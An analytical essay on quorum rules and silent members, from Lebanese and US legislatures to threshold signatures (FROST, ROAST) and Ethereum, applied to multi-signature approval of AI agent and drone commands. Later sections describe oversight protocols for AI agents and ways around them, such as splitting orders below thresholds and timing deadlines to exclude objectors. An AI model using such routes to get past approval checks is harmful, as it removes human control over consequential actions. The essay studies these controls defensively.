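Lebanon's parliament elects the president by secret ballot. Under Article 49 of the constitution, a candidate needs two-thirds of the 128 members, or 86 votes, to win in the first round, and an absolute majority of 65 in later rounds. The ordinary quorum for a sitting is also a majority, but parliament's leaders have read Article 49 as requiring 86 members to be present for every round of a presidential election. Some Lebanese lawyers dispute this reading.

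This is a true participation quorum, and it gives absentees an advantage that South Korea's rule did not. A candidate with 65 supporters can win the second round if the other 63 members vote no, but not if 43 of them leave the building. Since 2007 Lebanon has gone without a president three times:

| Vacancy | Length | Who became president |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 to May 2008 | 6 months | Michel Suleiman |
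| May 2014 to October 2016 | 29 months | Michel Aoun |
| October 2022 to January 2025 | 26 months | Joseph Aoun |

Boycotts helped to prolong all three vacancies, and twice the boycotters gained from the delay. The first vacancy ended after gunmen led by Hezbollah, an armed Shia movement and political party, seized parts of Beirut. The Doha agreement then gave the opposition 11 of 30 cabinet seats, just over a third, which was enough to block major decisions. During the second vacancy, Michel Aoun's bloc and Hezbollah stayed away from dozens of sessions until enough of their rivals accepted Aoun as president.

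The third vacancy shows how the rule works. On June 14, 2023, Jihad Azour, an official at the International Monetary Fund, won 59 votes in the first round, and Sleiman Frangieh, whom Hezbollah supported, won 51. Azour was six votes short of the 65 needed to win the second round. Frangieh's supporters left before it could begin, and parliament did not try again for almost 19 months. In January 2025, the army commander Joseph Aoun received 71 votes in the first round. Hezbollah and its allies then supported him, and he won the second with 99.

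Defenders of the two-thirds quorum argue that Lebanon shares power among religious communities and that a president whom a third of parliament rejects could endanger the peace. But the quorum can only block a candidate, not make the parties agree on another, and each vacancy lasted until fighting, foreign pressure or exhaustion led some of them to change their position.

The default in these years was lawful, since the constitution passes the president's powers to the cabinet, but it was much harder to tolerate than a delayed farm policy. From 2022 the cabinet was a caretaker government with limited authority, Lebanon's banks had collapsed, and by the end of 2023 the country was at war. The party leaders who kept parliament from voting could bear this better than most Lebanese could, and they preferred it to a president from the other side. The harm a default does to the public may therefore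 put little pressure on the people prolonging it, and can even give them more bargaining power if their opponents are more anxious to end it.

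## Can a body count around its absent members?

Lebanon's boycotts depended on how parliament's leaders read the quorum rule. A majority that can't bring its opponents back by arrest or fines can sometimes change how the quorum is counted so that the majority no longer needs them.

### Silent members in the room

Until 1890, the US House counted only yes and no votes towards its quorum. The Republican Speaker, Thomas Reed, had a majority of just a few seats, so when a handful of Republicans were absent, the Democrats could prevent a quorum by not voting. On January 29 of that year, they sat silent during a vote on a disputed election, and the total fell just short of a quorum. Reed told the clerk to record the silent Democrats as present. When James McCreary of Kentucky denied that the Speaker had any right to count him, Reed answered that he was stating a fact and asked whether McCreary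 denied being there.

The House wrote the practice into its rules two weeks later. With 330 members and a quorum of 166, blocking business still took 165 people. But they now had to leave the chamber and give up their chance to speak and vote no. Some tried to get out during the count. Reed had the doors locked, and Constantine Kilgore of Texas kicked one open.

The House used the new method to pass a bill that taxed imported worsted cloth as woollen cloth. Importers soon sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the count in *United States v. Ballin* (1892). Justice David Brewer wrote that 138 members had voted, all in favour, and that the clerk had listed another 74 who were present but refused to vote, which made 212. The court held that the constitution required only that a majority be present, whatever those members thought or did, and that the House could choose any method "reasonably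 certain to ascertain the fact".

The 138 supporters were only about 42 percent of the membership, but Reed accepted this. In his manual of procedure, which the Washington State Legislature reproduces, he wrote that "Those who sit silent are regarded as consenting to the result." Laruelle and Valenciano describe a norm in Norway's parliament that every member attends and votes either yes or no, which avoids the problem of silent members.

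Reed's method also depends on an honest and accurate count by a presiding officer who wants a particular result. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 4* describes a September 1890 vote that recorded only 164 members. Reed counted the House himself and announced 166, exactly the number he needed. Charles Crisp, a Democrat, asked for a second count by one member from each party, and the two found 164.

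Democrats dropped Reed's rule after they won the House. As minority leader, Reed then had Republicans sit silent until the Democrats restored the rule in 1894.

### Absent members who send a proxy

In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the House began letting absent members vote by proxy and counting them towards the quorum. An absent member sent the clerk a signed letter naming a colleague, who cast the vote according to the member's exact instructions.

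On December 23, 2022, the House used its proxy voting rule to pass a $1.7 trillion spending law by 225 votes to 201, with one member voting "present". Wilson (2026), in *Texas v. Blanche*, reports that 226 members took part by proxy. That leaves 201 who took part in person (by coincidence, also the number of no votes), fewer than the 216 needed for a majority of the 431 serving members. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, asked how a quorum could be present. The member in the chair replied that proxies counted under the House's rules.

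Texas sued in 2023 under its attorney general, Ken Paxton, who later tried to have thirteen Democrats removed for breaking quorum in Austin. The state wanted to stop the federal government from enforcing one part of the law against it, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for pregnant workers. A federal trial judge ruled for Texas in 2024. In August 2025, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that ruling by two to one. The full court set the panel's decision aside the following January, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Congress Covid Proxy Vote Gets Full Fifth Circuit Review* (2026). On November 20, 2026, the full court ruled for Texas by nine votes to eight.

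Courts normally accept that Congress passed a bill if the presiding officers of both chambers have signed it, and don't investigate further. The full court held that this practice did not protect the law because nobody disputed the facts. The House had accurately recorded its proxies, and Texas could use that record to challenge the law.

Judge Cory Wilson's opinion for the majority held that the Quorum Clause requires members to be physically present. He had argued this in more detail in *Texas v. Bondi*, when he dissented from Judge James Graves's opinion (2025). Wilson reasoned that under *Ballin*, the House may choose how to count the members present, but it can't redefine "present" to include people who are somewhere else. The Quorum Clause lets a minority compel absent members to attend, which suggests that the framers were thinking of people who had to travel to the Capitol. They also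 knew about proxies, since Benjamin Franklin's plan for an earlier national government allowed proxy votes but didn't count them toward the quorum. Wilson left open whether a member could be present by live video.

Graves replied that the clause does not contain the word "physical", and that *Ballin* leaves the method to the House. Both sides in the case agreed that the quorum exists to stop a minority from ruling. He pointed out that more than 99 percent of members had taken part in the 2022 vote and that a majority had voted yes, so a ruling for Texas would let the losing side win years later. He also worried about emergencies that keep Congress from meeting in its usual place.

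His historical evidence was unanimous consent, in which a chamber acts without a recorded vote as long as nobody objects. The Senate has used it since 1789, often with almost nobody there, and has confirmed 69 Supreme Court justices this way. Wilson answered that each session still has to start with a real quorum. The chamber then presumes that the quorum continues until a member questions it or a recorded vote shows otherwise. One member can therefore stop business in a nearly empty chamber by pointing out that it lacks a quorum. Roy tried this in 2022, but the proxy rule made his objection useless. Wilson's reply answers much of the argument from history, though it also means that physical presence matters only when somebody insists on it.

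Graves dissented again in November 2026. According to *US House unconstitutionally passed spending bill in 2022, court rules* (Raymond, 2026), he called the ruling "illogical, inexplicable, and invalid" and asked why the court had blocked only "one small sliver" of a law it thought the House had never validly passed. One reason is that Texas had asked for no more, and the trial judge had found that the state could challenge only the provision on pregnant workers. *Court Rules House Proxy Voting Unconstitutional in 9 to 8 Vote* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the eight dissenters wrote two opinions. In the shorter one, Judge Catharina Haynes thought the court was wrong to overrule the House on such a matter.

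The rest of the spending law remains in force, including new rules for counting presidential electoral votes and a ban on TikTok on government devices. Gibbs (2026) explains in *Federal laws under threat after court ruling* that anyone who wants to overturn those parts would have to bring a separate case. Supporters of the pregnant workers' law expect the Supreme Court to take up the dispute, but by early December there was no report that the Justice Department, which had defended the proxy rule, had asked the Court to do so.

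Proxies would not have helped against a real boycott, because members trying to break the quorum would not have sent proxy letters. The rule only kept opponents of a bill from gaining power by accident when its supporters were sick or stuck at home. Its main danger was that it could concentrate power in a few members. Each member could hold up to ten proxies, so 20 people in the chamber could have made a quorum of 218. Some members also cited the pandemic in their letters but spent the day at political events.

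### Seats that nobody has filled

A vacant seat has the same effect as an absent member if the body counts that seat when setting its quorum. When Southern states left the Union in 1861, the US House shrank from 237 members to 183. A quorum based on the old membership would have been 119, and 65 of the remaining members could have blocked business by staying away. The Speaker ruled that a quorum was a majority of the members chosen, or 92, so 92 members would have had to stay away to block business.

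The House took decades to settle which seats count when setting a quorum. In the September 1890 dispute, four seats were vacant, so the quorum was 164 if vacancies didn't count and 166 if they did. Reed chose 166 because he was unsure of the precedents, then announced the following March that 164 had been right. By 1906 the Speaker was counting only members "chosen, sworn, and living" who had not resigned or lost their seats by a decision of the House. This rule lets a legislature keep working after deaths and resignations, but it carries the same risk as in Texas that removing opponents lowers the quorum.

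A fixed quorum gives power to whoever appoints and removes the members. The US National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, has five seats and needs three members to act. In late 2007, when the board was about to fall to two members, it delegated its powers to a panel of three, and the two who remained decided almost 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five to four that two members lacked the authority to decide them. In January 2025 President Trump denied the board a quorum without any boycott by dismissing one of the three members then serving, and it could not issue decisions for most of that year.

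South Korea's Constitutional Court faced the same problem shortly before President Yoon declared martial law. It has nine justices, and by law at least seven must hear a case. Three were due to retire on October 17, 2024. The National Assembly had the right to choose their successors, but its parties could not agree on how to divide the seats. Three days before the retirements, the court suspended the seven-justice rule for vacancies caused by retirement.

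Lee Jin-sook, the head of the Korea Communications Commission, had asked for the suspension. The Assembly had impeached her in August, which removed her powers until the court ruled. Without the suspension, the court could not have ruled with only six justices, and an Assembly majority could have kept any official it impeached out of office indefinitely by leaving the court short of judges. The court had good grounds for intervening, but it was also suspending a limit on its own power, and nobody else could review that decision.

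The suspension left in place a separate constitutional rule that at least six justices must agree to remove an impeached official. On a full court of nine, it takes four justices to prevent removal, but on a court of six, any one of them can. When the Assembly impeached Yoon in December, the court could hear his case, but a single justice could have returned him to office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint the three justices the Assembly had finally chosen. His replacement appointed two on December 31, which brought the court to eight and raised the number needed to save Yoon to three. Lowering a participation quorum therefore lets a body with vacancies meet, but if the approval quorum stays the same, each vacancy still works like a no vote.

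Lee's own case also concerned vacancies. The Assembly had impeached her because she and one colleague had approved directors for public broadcasters while the other three seats on her five-member commission were empty. In January 2025 the court split four to four, so she kept her job. Half the justices thought two members were enough when only two were serving, and the other half thought the commission needed at least three. If a body leaves vacancies out of the count and sets no minimum, its last two members can exercise all its powers.

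### A boycott that forfeited a veto

In January 1950 the Soviet Union stopped attending the United Nations Security Council. It objected that the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat after the Communists had won the civil war. The Council then had eleven members. Most decisions needed seven votes, and each of the five permanent members, including the Soviet Union and China, had a veto.

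North Korea invaded the South on June 25. The Council met the same day and called on the North to withdraw, by nine votes to none with Yugoslavia abstaining. Two days later it recommended, with exactly seven votes, that UN members help defend the South. On July 7 it approved a military command under the United States, also with seven votes. The Soviet delegate, Jacob Malik, was in New York that June and could have attended and vetoed the first two resolutions.

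The Soviet government argued that the resolutions were illegal because Article 27(3) of the UN Charter required seven votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", and an absent member has not concurred. It also rejected the Nationalist delegate's vote, without which the second and third resolutions had only six votes.

The other members relied on the Council's practice, since 1946, of letting resolutions pass when a permanent member attended and abstained, although the text seems to require its vote. They saw no reason to give an absent member more power than one that abstained. Article 28 also requires every member to keep a representative at the UN's headquarters so that the Council can meet at any time, and a country that breaks this duty has a weak claim to benefit from the breach.

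However, abstaining is not quite the same as staying away, because a delegate who abstains has heard the proposal and chosen not to stop it, while an absent one may have had no chance to object. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that a voluntary abstention does not block a resolution, citing the Security Council's consistent practice, but it did not rule on absence. Whether absence blocks a resolution has stayed a mostly theoretical question because no permanent member has repeated a boycott of that length.

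Under the Security Council's practice, a permanent member must attend to use its veto. The Soviet Union returned on August 1, 1950, and vetoed a resolution on Korea that September. This rule could be abused by calling a meeting at short notice when a likely objector cannot attend. France exploited the opposite rule in 1965, when absence blocked a unanimous decision but abstention did not.

### Business that needs a smaller quorum

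After the Soviet delegate returned, the United States and its allies took the matter to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In November 1950 the Assembly gave itself a procedure for recommending action, including the use of force, when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. The Assembly's recommendations are not binding, so the procedure only partly replaced the Council's powers.

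Wisconsin's Republicans found a more complete way around a boycott in 2011. Governor Scott Walker wanted to end most collective bargaining for most public employees through a bill that also dealt with the state budget. Wisconsin requires three-fifths of a chamber's members to be present to pass bills that spend money, raise taxes or create debt. That meant 20 of the Senate's 33 members, and the Republicans had 19 seats. All 14 Democrats went to Illinois on February 17, which left the Senate one member short, so the return of any one of them would have allowed a vote.

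Other bills needed only a majority of 17. On March 9 a committee removed the spending provisions, and the Senate passed the rest within hours by 18 votes to 1. The Democrats returned three days later. They had kept their power over the budget but failed to protect collective bargaining, which was why they had left the state.

This method depends on who decides which kind of business a bill counts as. The shortened bill still affected the state's finances by making public employees pay more towards their pensions and health insurance, and opponents said it still needed the larger quorum. The main lawsuit, however, was about how quickly the committee had met. A trial judge struck the law down because the committee had given less than two hours' notice of its meeting, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court reinstated it by four votes to three.

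If an AI system requires more signatures for large operations than for small ones, an officer could try to get around the requirement by splitting a large operation into smaller orders. Forty orders for ten drones each may pass where one order for 400 drones would not, unless the system adds them up.

### Silence as consent

NATO decides by consensus, without voting. To avoid long meetings, it often uses a silence procedure. The secretary general circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft becomes a decision unless a member objects in writing before then. This is a rejection quorum of one, so a government cannot block a decision by staying away, but any government can block one by objecting openly.

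In February 2003 NATO Secretary General George Robertson used the silence procedure for a plan to help defend Turkey in case of war with Iraq. France and Belgium, with German support, broke the silence on the morning of the deadline because they thought military planning would make the war look inevitable. NATO then moved the question to its Defence Planning Committee. France had not sat on that committee since 1966, and without it the others persuaded Belgium and Germany to agree within a week. The silence procedure had shown who objected and left them free to bargain, but the change of committee removed France from the decision.

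The UN General Assembly adopted a silence procedure in March 2020 so that it could keep making decisions while the pandemic stopped its 193 members from meeting. A draft passed if no member objected within a set period of at least 72 hours. The Assembly normally decides by a majority or two-thirds of those voting, so the procedure gave every country a veto it did not otherwise have. Several governments used that veto in April to block a Russian draft that criticized sanctions.

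The safety risk is that a member who would have objected may not see the message. Even governments, which have diplomats on duty to watch for deadlines, may struggle with a long text sent out before a holiday. Software timeouts that treat an expired deadline as approval carry the same risk.

### How the methods compare

| Change to the count | Effect on safety | Effect on liveness |
|---|---|---|
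| Count silent members in the room | Depends on an honest count | Improves, but opponents can still leave |
| Count proxies | A few people may hold many votes | Improves when supporters are ill, not when opponents boycott |
| Leave out vacant seats | Very few members may end up deciding | Improves, unless a fixed number must still vote yes |
| Treat absence as abstention | A member kept away loses its veto | Improves until the boycotter returns |
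| Move business to a smaller quorum | The majority may choose which rule applies | Improves for business that it can move |
| Treat silence as consent | An objector who misses the deadline counts as agreeing | Improves against absence, but one objector can block |

In many of these cases, people changed the count because they needed to for a dispute already under way. Reed ruled in the middle of a vote, and Wisconsin's Republicans split their bill three weeks into a walkout. Reed's rule lasted because the Democrats later needed it too. The House's proxy rule never gained support from both parties, and Republicans dropped it when they took control in January 2023.

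## What do digital signing systems do about signers who stay silent?

In 1890, Speaker Reed could see the silent Democrats he counted towards the quorum. But signing software has only the messages it receives, so its designers must decide in advance what it does when too few arrive.

### From request to signature

In the drone example, officials sign separately and in any order, so if one stays silent, the fifth official's signature can replace the missing one.

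Many newer systems produce a single combined signature instead. In a threshold signature scheme, the whole group has one public key, and each signer holds a share of the matching private key. Any m signers can produce a valid signature together, and fewer can't. The best-known scheme of this kind is FROST, which *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026) describes as a benchmark for the field. Its specification, the RFC Editor's *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, sets out two rounds of messages:

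1. Each signer who is willing to take part generates two secret random numbers, to use only once, and sends a public commitment to them to a coordinator, a computer that relays messages.
2. The coordinator chooses at least m of these signers and sends each of them the text of the order and everyone's commitments.
3. Each chosen signer checks the text, computes a signature share and returns it.
4. The coordinator adds the shares together. The control software can then check the result against the group's public key, as it would any ordinary signature.

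Signer i computes the share like this:

zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢρᵢ + λᵢsᵢc

Here dᵢ and eᵢ are the two one-time numbers, and sᵢ is the signer's share of the private key. The other three values tie the signer's reply to one attempt: ρᵢ depends on the text and on everyone's commitments, λᵢ depends on which signers the coordinator chose, and c depends on the text and the combined commitments. If six of seven chosen signers reply and the seventh doesn't, the six replies are useless, and an eighth signer can't replace the seventh. The coordinator has to start again with a different group and new one-time numbers.

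A signer can ruin a signing attempt by sending a bad share or by sending nothing. The coordinator can test each share and identify whoever sent a bad one, but it has nothing to test when a signer stays silent. The FROST specification assumes that each application will detect which signers failed to take part and decide how to respond.

Digital signing systems find it hard even to detect that a signer is staying silent. Ruffing points out in *ROAST*, a conference talk on a remedy for silent signers, that the internet does not guarantee when a message will arrive. A signer whom the coordinator has given up on may answer a second later. The coordinator therefore can't tell refusal from illness, coercion or a broken link. The control software has even less information. It receives either a complete signature or nothing, so it can't distinguish an order that is one share short from one that nobody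 signed.

Coercion can also produce a signature. A share from an official acting under threat passes every test that a willing official's share would pass.

Another drawback of combined signatures for governments is that they hide who signed. Ruffing explains that separate signatures reveal which signers approved a payment, while a threshold signature looks like one person's signature. Bitcoin users may want that privacy, and they save on fees because the network has less data to store. A ministry gains little from either benefit, and it can't tell who signed an order unless the coordinator keeps a record of the shares.

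### How much silence a quorum can survive

A system that can't learn why signers are silent can still set its threshold low enough to tolerate some of them. The upper limit is the one that He and Yu derive in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, published in July 2026. With N signers, of whom up to f may deliberately withhold and up to u honest ones may give no usable signature (for instance, because they endorse a different version of the order), the threshold q must satisfy:

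q ≤ N − f − u

If two of ten signers may withhold their signatures and one honest signer's support is unusable, the quorum q can be at most 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. Under a 7-of-10 rule, it takes four signers to block a command, one more than the three who may be silent.

If liveness were the only concern, the best threshold would be one. Safety sets two lower limits. One is the familiar condition that q must exceed f + e, the corrupt and mistaken signers who might approve a bad order. The other prevents two groups from authorizing contradictory orders. If five of ten signatures were enough, five officials could order the drones to withdraw while the other five ordered them to stay. If six were enough, any two groups of six would share at least two signers, but these could be the two corrupt ones, who would happily sign both orders. Two groups of seven share at least four signers, so at least two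 honest people would have to sign both, which He and Yu assume honest signers never do. In general, two groups of q signers share at least 2q − N members, and this overlap must be larger than f:

2q − N > f

For the panel of ten, this requires at least seven signatures. Liveness allows at most seven, so only a 7-of-10 rule works, and it also withstands up to four honest mistakes. The margin disappears quickly if more people may be silent:

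| Signers (N) | May withhold (f) | Honest but unusable (u) | Lowest q that prevents contradictory orders | Highest q that preserves liveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

In the third row no threshold works, and adding an eleventh signer solves the problem.

The value of u is hard to set because an average absence rate isn't enough. He and Yu warn that a shared cause, such as an outage at one provider, can affect many signers together. If all ten officials depend on the same secure telephone network, a year of ordinary sick leave is little help in estimating how many could sign on the night that network fails. The bound also guarantees only that a good order will eventually get its signatures once messages are getting through, not that they will arrive within the hour.

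### Working around silent signers

With FROST alone, a single silent signer can stall a signing attempt if the coordinator chooses that person. This can happen even under a 7-of-10 rule, which should let the group sign with three members silent. ROAST, a protocol that runs on top of FROST, removes this extra veto.

In *ROAST*, Ruffing, Jin and Nick explain the problem with a story about a council of 13 in which seven members must sign each bill. Each bill must be on paper that carries the watermarks of exactly the seven members who will sign it. The council's secretary may wait forever for one member who claims to be checking the text. He could prepare a copy for every possible group of seven, but that would take 1,716 copies. If 67 of 100 members had to sign, the number of possible groups would have 27 digits.

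The secretary keeps a list of members who are free. Whenever the list has seven names, he crosses them off and gives those members a copy to sign. A member goes back on the list only after signing, so nobody can hold up more than one copy at a time.

ROAST's coordinator does the same with FROST sessions. Suppose that on the 7-of-10 panel, three signers say they are ready and then go quiet. In the worst case the protocol runs like this:

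- The first group of seven includes one of the silent signers. Six reply, and together with the three not yet chosen, nine signers are free.
- The second group includes another silent signer. Six reply, leaving eight free.
- The third group includes the last silent signer. Six reply, leaving seven free.
- The fourth group contains only willing signers, and it produces the signature.

Each reply also carries a fresh commitment for the next session, which saves a round of messages. The coordinator leaves stalled sessions open, so it never has to decide that anyone has failed. If a slow signer's share arrives later, that session may finish first. Since n − m signers can each hold up one session, the coordinator needs to start at most n − m + 1 sessions, or four on this panel.

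Ruffing's team tested a ROAST prototype with the coordinator in San Francisco and all the signers on one server in Frankfurt. In a group of 100 that needed 67 signers, 33 answered the first round and then crashed. The remaining 67 still produced a signature in 0.7 seconds when the crashes were uncoordinated, and in about seven seconds when the 33 worked together to spoil as many sessions as possible. Schacher (2024), who built ROAST into a larger library of signing software, found it slower but more robust than FROST.

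The coordinator can stop relaying messages, though it can't forge a signature. Ruffing suggests running n − m + 1 copies of the protocol, each with a different signer as coordinator. At most n − m signers are malicious, so at least one copy has an honest coordinator. On the 7-of-10 panel, this would quadruple the communication.

These tests used automated signers that reply in milliseconds. Officials who take ten minutes to read an order would need up to 40 minutes for four sessions, and each might have to approve the same text several times. A ministry could avoid the problem by collecting separate signatures, since one person's silence wouldn't invalidate anyone else's signature. With either ROAST or separate signatures, four holdouts on the 7-of-10 panel still block the order, because neither method lowers the threshold.

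### Shrinking the weight of absent signers

Ethereum, the blockchain network behind the cryptocurrency ether, can recover after a blocking set falls silent. Its validators deposit ether as a stake, and their votes count in proportion to it. The network makes its record final when validators with at least two-thirds of the total stake vote for the same version. If validators with more than a third of the stake are silent, new payments can still enter the record, but they don't become final.

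Once more than four voting periods, or epochs, have passed without a final decision, Ethereum starts an "inactivity leak" that gradually removes the stake of validators who aren't voting. An epoch lasts 6.4 minutes, so the leak begins after roughly half an hour. Each validator has an inactivity score, which rises by 4 for every epoch missed and falls by 1 for every epoch in which the validator votes. Under the formula that Ethereum adopted in 2022, a validator who misses an epoch loses

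stake × inactivity score ÷ 2²⁶

After t missed epochs the score is 4t, so the penalty grows with every epoch, and the total loss grows roughly with the square of the time. A validator that is absent throughout keeps about exp(−t² ÷ 2²⁵) of its stake. It loses about 0.15 percent on the first day, so a short breakdown does little damage, but it loses a quarter of its stake within two weeks. Once the network is reaching final decisions again, every score falls by an additional 16 per epoch.

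Suppose validators with 60 percent of the stake are voting and the rest are silent. The active group reaches two-thirds of the total once the silent validators' stake has shrunk from 40 to 30, since 60 is two-thirds of 90. That takes about 3,100 epochs, or 14 days, after which the network can make its record final again. No one has to outvote the absent validators or find out why they are absent.

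The leak penalizes validators whose votes don't appear in the record, but other validators decide what goes into the record. A coalition with 60 percent of the stake could therefore leave out the minority's votes. The recorded votes would then fall short of two-thirds, and the leak would start. After two weeks, honest validators who had been voting all along would have lost a quarter of their stake, and the coalition would have the two-thirds it needs to make final decisions alone.

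A broken network can do similar damage without any conspiracy. If a cable failure splits the validators into two equal halves, each half appears silent to the other. After about three weeks of leaking, each half holds two-thirds of the stake it still counts. This restores liveness but gives up safety, because the two halves can finalize contradictory records.

A similar rule for government signers would carry both risks. Suppose each member of a ten-member panel starts with a weight of 1, an order needs 70 percent of the total weight, and each absent member's weight shrinks over time. Six officials who cut off the other four could authorize orders once each absent member's weight fell below about 0.64. Ethereum's users could respond to such a takeover by abandoning the captured record and agreeing on another, but a drone in the field would carry out orders signed by whatever quorum its software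 recognizes.

### Proving who caused a stall

An inactivity leak would be fairer if it penalized only validators who had really failed to do their part. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) studies when a protocol can, after a long stall, produce evidence against some of the participants responsible and never against an honest one.

Whether a system can hold silent signers accountable depends on how often the network fails. Computer scientists usually assume either that every message arrives within a known time, or that messages may be late until some unknown moment and arrive promptly after it. Under the second assumption, a silent participant can always blame the network. Lewis-Pye and colleagues defined cases in between, in which the network may be unreliable for at most a fraction x of any sufficiently long period. They proved that a system can hold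 participants accountable for stalls exactly when x is less than one half and the adversary controls fewer than half of the participants.

Both limits make intuitive sense. Suppose participants regularly sign complaints about anyone they haven't heard from. If more than half of them complain about the same person, at least one of the complaints is honest. An honest participant might complain about another honest one when the network is down, but the network is down less than half the time, so it can't fully explain a majority complaining about someone more than half the time. If the network could be down half the time, silence for half the period could come from either a bad signer or a bad connection.

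This is a mathematical result about computers that follow a fixed protocol. Applying it to officials would be awkward because the evidence shows that someone didn't send a required message but not why, so an official locked in a cell would look as guilty as a conspirator. The method also needs a long record, so it suits persistent abstention better than a single order that lapses in an hour. A plotter who controls the network for more than half of the recorded period could also make honest officials look guilty.

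Officials would also need to know which message the protocol requires. If it requires an approval, anyone who refuses to approve an order violates the protocol. If it requires either an approval or a signed refusal, only people who send nothing come under suspicion.

### What happens at the deadline

A more familiar way to deal with silence is a deadline, which sets when the system stops waiting but doesn't reveal why a signer hasn't answered. The order can then fail, go to someone else for a decision, or go to a substitute signer. If a signature rule treated silence as consent, as NATO does, an order could be approved without anyone having signed it.

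Several 2026 designs for controlling AI agents combine these options. The most detailed voting rule comes from He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*. Before an agent can make a risky change to a computer system, several evaluators, mostly automated, each approve, reject or abstain. The rule has an approval threshold k and a separate rejection threshold r:

- The system rejects the change if at least r evaluators reject it, or if any evaluator with a veto does.
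- It approves the change if at least k evaluators approve and neither condition for rejection applies.
- In every other case it escalates the decision.

The prototype had seven evaluators and required four approvals for high-risk changes, from at least three different kinds of evaluator. Leaving aside that last requirement and the vetoes, suppose the rejection threshold is three:

| Approve | Reject | Abstain or silent | Result |
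|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | Approved |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Rejected |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Escalated |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | Escalated |

In the first two rows, three opponents lose if they stay silent but win if they refuse openly. A plain 4-of-7 signature rule gives them no such reason to refuse openly. The incentive exists whenever r is smaller than n − k + 1, the number who can prevent approval by staying silent. If r equals that number, refusing takes as many people as staying silent, but it ends the matter instead of passing the decision to someone else.

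If the software acts as soon as the fourth approval arrives, three refusals made a minute later have no effect, but if it waits for everyone, one silent evaluator can block the decision indefinitely. A working version needs a fixed period for objections and an escalation procedure that doesn't just return the request to the person who made it.

He and Yu ran their prototype on 10,000 simulated requests, and it blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones. They introduced faults such as out-of-date information, missing context and malformed answers from evaluators, but they don't list an evaluator failing to answer. The paper specifies that a missing quorum leads to rejection or escalation, but the experiment doesn't test this.

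*The Honest Quorum Problem* handles a missing quorum in a similar way. If too few validators endorse a request, the system either escalates or declines to act, and He and Yu stress that it should not conclude that the request was bad. Their estimates of error and unavailability expire, typically after 30 days, and the system then turns to human reviewers or raises the threshold to N − f. On the panel of ten, with two corrupt signers, that would mean eight signatures. If the corrupt signers withheld theirs, one honest signer's illness would block the request.

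Faramesh, a control system that checks each action an AI agent proposes, can permit, defer or deny the action. It can defer an action until a human approves or rejects it, a time limit expires or new information arrives. Fatmi's *Faramesh* (2026) specifies that a timeout or system failure leads to denial. If a human approves the action, the system records the approval and checks the action again under the current rules before releasing it, so an order that was acceptable when the official received it can still fail if circumstances have changed. A permit can also expire before anyone uses it.

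Fatmi's guarantee of liveness means only that every proposed action will receive a decision, and "defer" counts as a decision. A system could therefore leave a fully justified action waiting indefinitely and still be live. Liveness for signature rules is stronger because it requires a properly supported command to go ahead.

In Fatmi's tests, all 200 cases involving a timeout or an emergency stop ended in denial or deferral. In another test, 500 copies of a request waited for one approval, and all received the same answer within milliseconds of the approval arriving. These results support the claim that the software doesn't act by default when something breaks. They don't show whether any of the 200 cases involved a human who never replied, and the tests ran on a single computer.

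The Unified Policy Architecture leaves more to the organization using it. The system suspends any action that needs human approval, then continues it if approved and ends it if rejected. If the request times out, the system may either "Terminate or Hold" the action (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*). If it terminates a dangerous command, somebody has to resubmit the command before it can run, but a held command can run days later if one more approval arrives. Raghav and colleagues tested nine policy decisions, none involving a timeout, and the software gave the expected answer each time, including a request for human approval where the rules called for one.

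One of their examples shows how to choose the default outcome so that silence does little harm. A safety agent at a gas terminal may stop a transfer at once if validated sensors detect a leak, but it needs the control room supervisor's approval to restart. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the gas stays off. A similar rule for the drones over the city would require several signatures to send them out and fewer to bring them home.

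The gas terminal rule also names a role instead of a person, so whoever is supervisor on that shift could answer. Substitution is harder with signatures, because the substitute needs a valid key before the emergency starts. The FROST specification suggests that an application could exclude an uncooperative signer from future attempts, but it doesn't say how to replace one. Excluding one of ten signers while still requiring seven signatures would reduce the number needed to block a command from four to three. Appointing a deputy keeps that number at four, but whoever controls the deadline or the message system could then bypass a likely objector by making sure the request reaches them too late to answer.

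## Would withheld signatures on AI commands stop abuse or paralyse government?

Signing software can wait for a silent signer or turn to a substitute, but someone still has to decide whether officials should be able to block a command by staying silent. The case for allowing this starts with what a government loses when it replaces its staff with AI.

### The power to refuse

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an Institute for Law & AI article, O'Keefe (2026) gives one reason soldiers and civil servants might refuse illegal orders: they lack many of the legal protections that a president enjoys, so they have more to fear from breaking the law. An AI system doesn't fear prosecution or worry about its reputation after leaving government. It could also do more harm than one bad employee, because a single system could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies.

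Forethought adds that large bureaucracies have restrained governments by being slow, and AI could remove that restraint. More obedient AI doesn't help, because an AI that obeys someone planning a coup is still catastrophic.

Seven signers can't replace the thousands of people who could once refuse an order, but each has more power than most of those people had. The South Korean colonel who refused to clear the helicopters delayed them by 40 minutes, whereas three honest signers under a 5-of-7 rule can stop an order completely. A plotter also has to win over five people instead of one.

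A 5-of-7 panel can stop more unlawful orders than a single official while blocking fewer lawful ones. Suppose each signer independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order and a 10 percent chance of failing to sign a lawful one. An official approving orders alone would stop an unlawful order 50 percent of the time, and the panel would stop it about 77 percent of the time. The official would block a lawful order 10 percent of the time, and the panel less than 3 percent. The panel's advantage depends on its signers deciding independently. If one person appoints all seven, they may act more like a single official.

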